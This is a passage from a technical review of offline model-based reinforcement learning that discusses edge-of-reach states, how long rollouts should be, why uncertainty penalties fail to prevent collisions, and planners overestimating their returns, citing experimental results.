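In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) replaced the learned model in existing offline methods with the true environment and left everything else unchanged. The methods failed completely on most tasks, which suggests that errors in the learned model are not the only problem.

The cause was the short rollouts. A state is "edge-of-reach" if policies can reach it only on the last step of a rollout. The agent uses the value of such a state to update the value of the state before it, but never simulates an action from the edge-of-reach state itself, so nothing corrects errors in that state's value.

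Suppose the data cover positions 0 to 10 in a corridor with no rewards, the agent can move one position per step, and simulations last five steps. The agent can reach position 15 only on the last step. If its value network initially assigns position 15 a value of 50, updates with a discount factor of 0.99 raise the value of position 14 to 49.5 and that of position 10 to 47.5. The agent learns to walk towards a reward that doesn't exist, although every simulated step is correct. In a neural network, raising the values of nearby positions can also raise the value of position 15, so the estimates may grow without limit.

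Estimated values grew exponentially in the experiments of Sims and colleagues. Rewards simulated with the learned model stayed below 10 and did not exceed the true ones, but they would have had to be around 100 million to explain the estimated values. In a simple test environment, correcting only the values of the edge-of-reach states solved the problem.

Methods such as MOPO penalise model uncertainty. An exact model has no uncertainty, so the penalty vanishes even though the agent still needs it. Sims and colleagues conclude that these penalties work mainly because they happen to keep agents away from edge-of-reach states. Their own method, RAVL, makes the value estimates pessimistic instead and works with both learned and exact models. The experiments show that short rollouts can cause failure without any model error, but model errors may still be harmful, particularly with data sets much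 smaller than the standard benchmarks.

The problem arises only when an agent simulates from a fixed set of states and relies on a learned value at the end of each simulation. A planner that solves the Bellman equation for every state in a small problem has no edge-of-reach states. An online agent may have them, but it can eventually visit them and correct its values.

### How long a simulation should be

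The longer a simulation runs, the more it relies on the model and the less it relies on the value estimate at its end. Suppose that the reward predicted after t steps is too high by 0.01t, that the final value estimate is too high by E wherever the simulation stops, and that the discount factor is 0.99. Extending a simulation from H to H + 1 steps adds an error of 0.99^H × 0.01H from the model. It also removes an error of 0.99^H × 0.01E, because the value estimate is discounted once more. The extension therefore reduces the total error when H is less than E. The best simulation lasts one step if E is 1 and 200 steps if E is 200.

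This helps explain why experimental results conflict. When Xiao and colleagues tried fixed simulation lengths of 1, 3 and 5 steps with a model learned during the task, one step worked best in every environment. Their agent could correct its value estimates with new data. NEUBAY has neither new data nor a penalty to hold its value estimates down, so short simulations are much riskier for it.

Recent work with online agents also supports somewhat longer simulations. In *Model-Based Online Decision Making via Generative Trajectory Planning*, extending GTP's plans from one step to four raised its average return on all five locomotion tasks, for example from 10,372 to 13,944 on HalfCheetah. In a separate test of lengths up to 16, plans longer than four steps did worse on HalfCheetah, while performance levelled off on a task where a robot arm slides an object. The paper attributes the HalfCheetah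 decline to the difficulty of predicting contact with the ground. It calls the length of a plan the planning horizon, but GTP adds a learned value at the end of each plan, so this is a rollout length, and changing it leaves the discount factor the same.

*WIMLE* (2026) chose a simulation length for each task, mostly starting at one or two steps for easy tasks and eight for hard ones. On one difficult humanoid task, its agent remained stable with simulations of up to 40 steps. These results don't contradict Jiang and colleagues' finding about scarce data, because an agent can simulate many steps and still plan with a low discount factor.

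### Better predictions without better plans

Methods that track uncertainty assume that plans improve when the model is more accurate or when the planner avoids regions where the model is uncertain. *Learning from World Feedback* (Wang, 2026) tested both assumptions on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The robot can't observe the full state and relies on 32 distance readings. Wang trained four kinds of model on the same 200 episodes, about 57,000 transitions, and used the same planner with each. The planner compared 50 random sequences of ten actions and gave higher scores to those the model predicted would end closer to the goal.

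| Model | Prediction error after 10 steps | Average reward | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.72 | −1.97 | 12% |
| Ensemble of three physics-based models | 0.90 | −4.49 | 38% |
| Single physics-based model | 1.18 | −2.54 | 18% |
| Plain network | 1.47 | −2.15 | 14% |

The plain network's error was twice that of the recurrent one, but the rewards were nearly the same. In statistical tests, the three single models were equivalent to within 1 unit of reward, which is a wide margin for rewards of around −2. If the episodes are independent, the published confidence intervals are consistent with a difference of more than 1 between the recurrent network and the single physics-based model.

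Wang's ensemble predicted better than the single model of the same type but caused twice as many collisions. It averages predicted states rather than the returns of whole plans, so it may have failed in the same way as the merged prediction that points to a gap between two obstacles.

The planner's basic objective includes the distance to the goal and a small cost for large actions, but no cost for collisions, although a collision lowers the reward by 5. A better model can't help much if the objective omits the events that most affect the reward. This probably isn't the whole explanation, because rewards were also similar in a pendulum task without collisions, even though one model's error was eight times the other's. Wang limits the finding to tasks with hidden information and abrupt changes in cost or behaviour, and expects accuracy to matter more elsewhere.

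Wang then added a penalty for uncertainty. Collisions rose from 26% without the penalty to 34% with the strongest one. In this environment, uncertainty correlated only weakly (0.11) with closeness to obstacles, and near moving obstacles the correlation was slightly negative. The penalty therefore steered the robot towards predictable places, which were not necessarily safe. With 200 episodes per setting, the eight-point increase could be due to chance if the samples are treated as independent. However, Wang used matched episodes, which makes the comparison more precise.

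Penalising predicted closeness to an obstacle cut collisions to 1%, and a small network trained on past collisions cut them to 14%. Both gave the planner information about collisions that its basic objective lacked. The experiment is good evidence against using model uncertainty as a substitute for penalising dangerous events, but weaker evidence against penalties such as MOPO's, which are meant to stop a planner from exploiting errors in an objective that already includes those events.

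### Predicted and received returns

A more direct test for planner overfitting compares a plan's predicted return with the return the agent receives. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (Younger, 2026) makes this comparison for four planners that steer a simulated robot past hazards. Two of them, MPPI and CEM, sample many action sequences and concentrate on the best ones. A third improves a single plan by following the learned model's gradients, and the fourth does the same but can start from a plan found by MPPI. One might expect the gradient-based planners to exploit the model more, since they search it more precisely.

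| Rollout length | Predicted return minus received return, lowest to highest planner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.05 to 2.19 |
| 20 | 2.20 to 2.44 |
| 30 | 2.41 to 2.56 |

All four planners overestimated their returns by nearly the same amount. The overestimate is large given that no planner averaged more than about 2.6 per episode in the tests of different lengths. Younger attributes it to the value estimate at the end of each plan, which the training method deliberately biases towards the better outcomes in the data. A shared bias like this need not change which plan looks best. However, Younger did not measure this overestimate for a policy chosen without the model, so the comparison can't separate the bias from model exploitation common to all four planners.

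The measurement also leaves out many of the episodes where exploitation would probably do the most damage. To capture nearly all of the discounted return, Younger used only steps that were followed by at least 299 more in the same episode. An episode ends when the robot touches a hazard, and about two thirds of these failures happened within the first 300 steps, so most failed episodes contributed no data.

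Longer simulations made every planner safer, and at 20 and 30 steps the fourth planner had higher returns than MPPI and CEM with the same computing time. But Younger trained a separate model for each simulation length, so the improvement may come from the models rather than the longer simulations. More search had mixed effects. On the easier task, with 128 times as many sequences, CEM's return barely changed, but its failure rate rose from 18% to 26%. Planner overfitting would produce this pattern, but with about 120 episodes per setting, the increase could be due to chance.

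### Which experiments varied the data

Of these experiments, only one of Wang's varied the amount of data while keeping everything else the same. The plain network's prediction error fell from 3.42 with 25 episodes to 1.01 with 400, while the average reward rose only slightly, from −2.27 to −2.13. Even the smallest data set contained about 7,000 transitions, and the planner still did not penalize collisions.

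None of the experiments varied how evenly a fixed amount of data was spread over states and actions. Ni and colleagues compared data sets of different quality and coverage, but these also differed in other ways, such as the task and the policy that produced the data. Sims and colleagues varied the accuracy of the model but not the data behind it. Younger used one fixed data set of about 0.9 million transitions for one task and one of about 1.2 million for another, while GTP and the agents of Xiao and colleagues collected new data as they learned. The evidence for long simulations therefore comes mainly from agents with far more data than the 50 to 500 transitions for which Jiang and colleagues found short planning horizons best.
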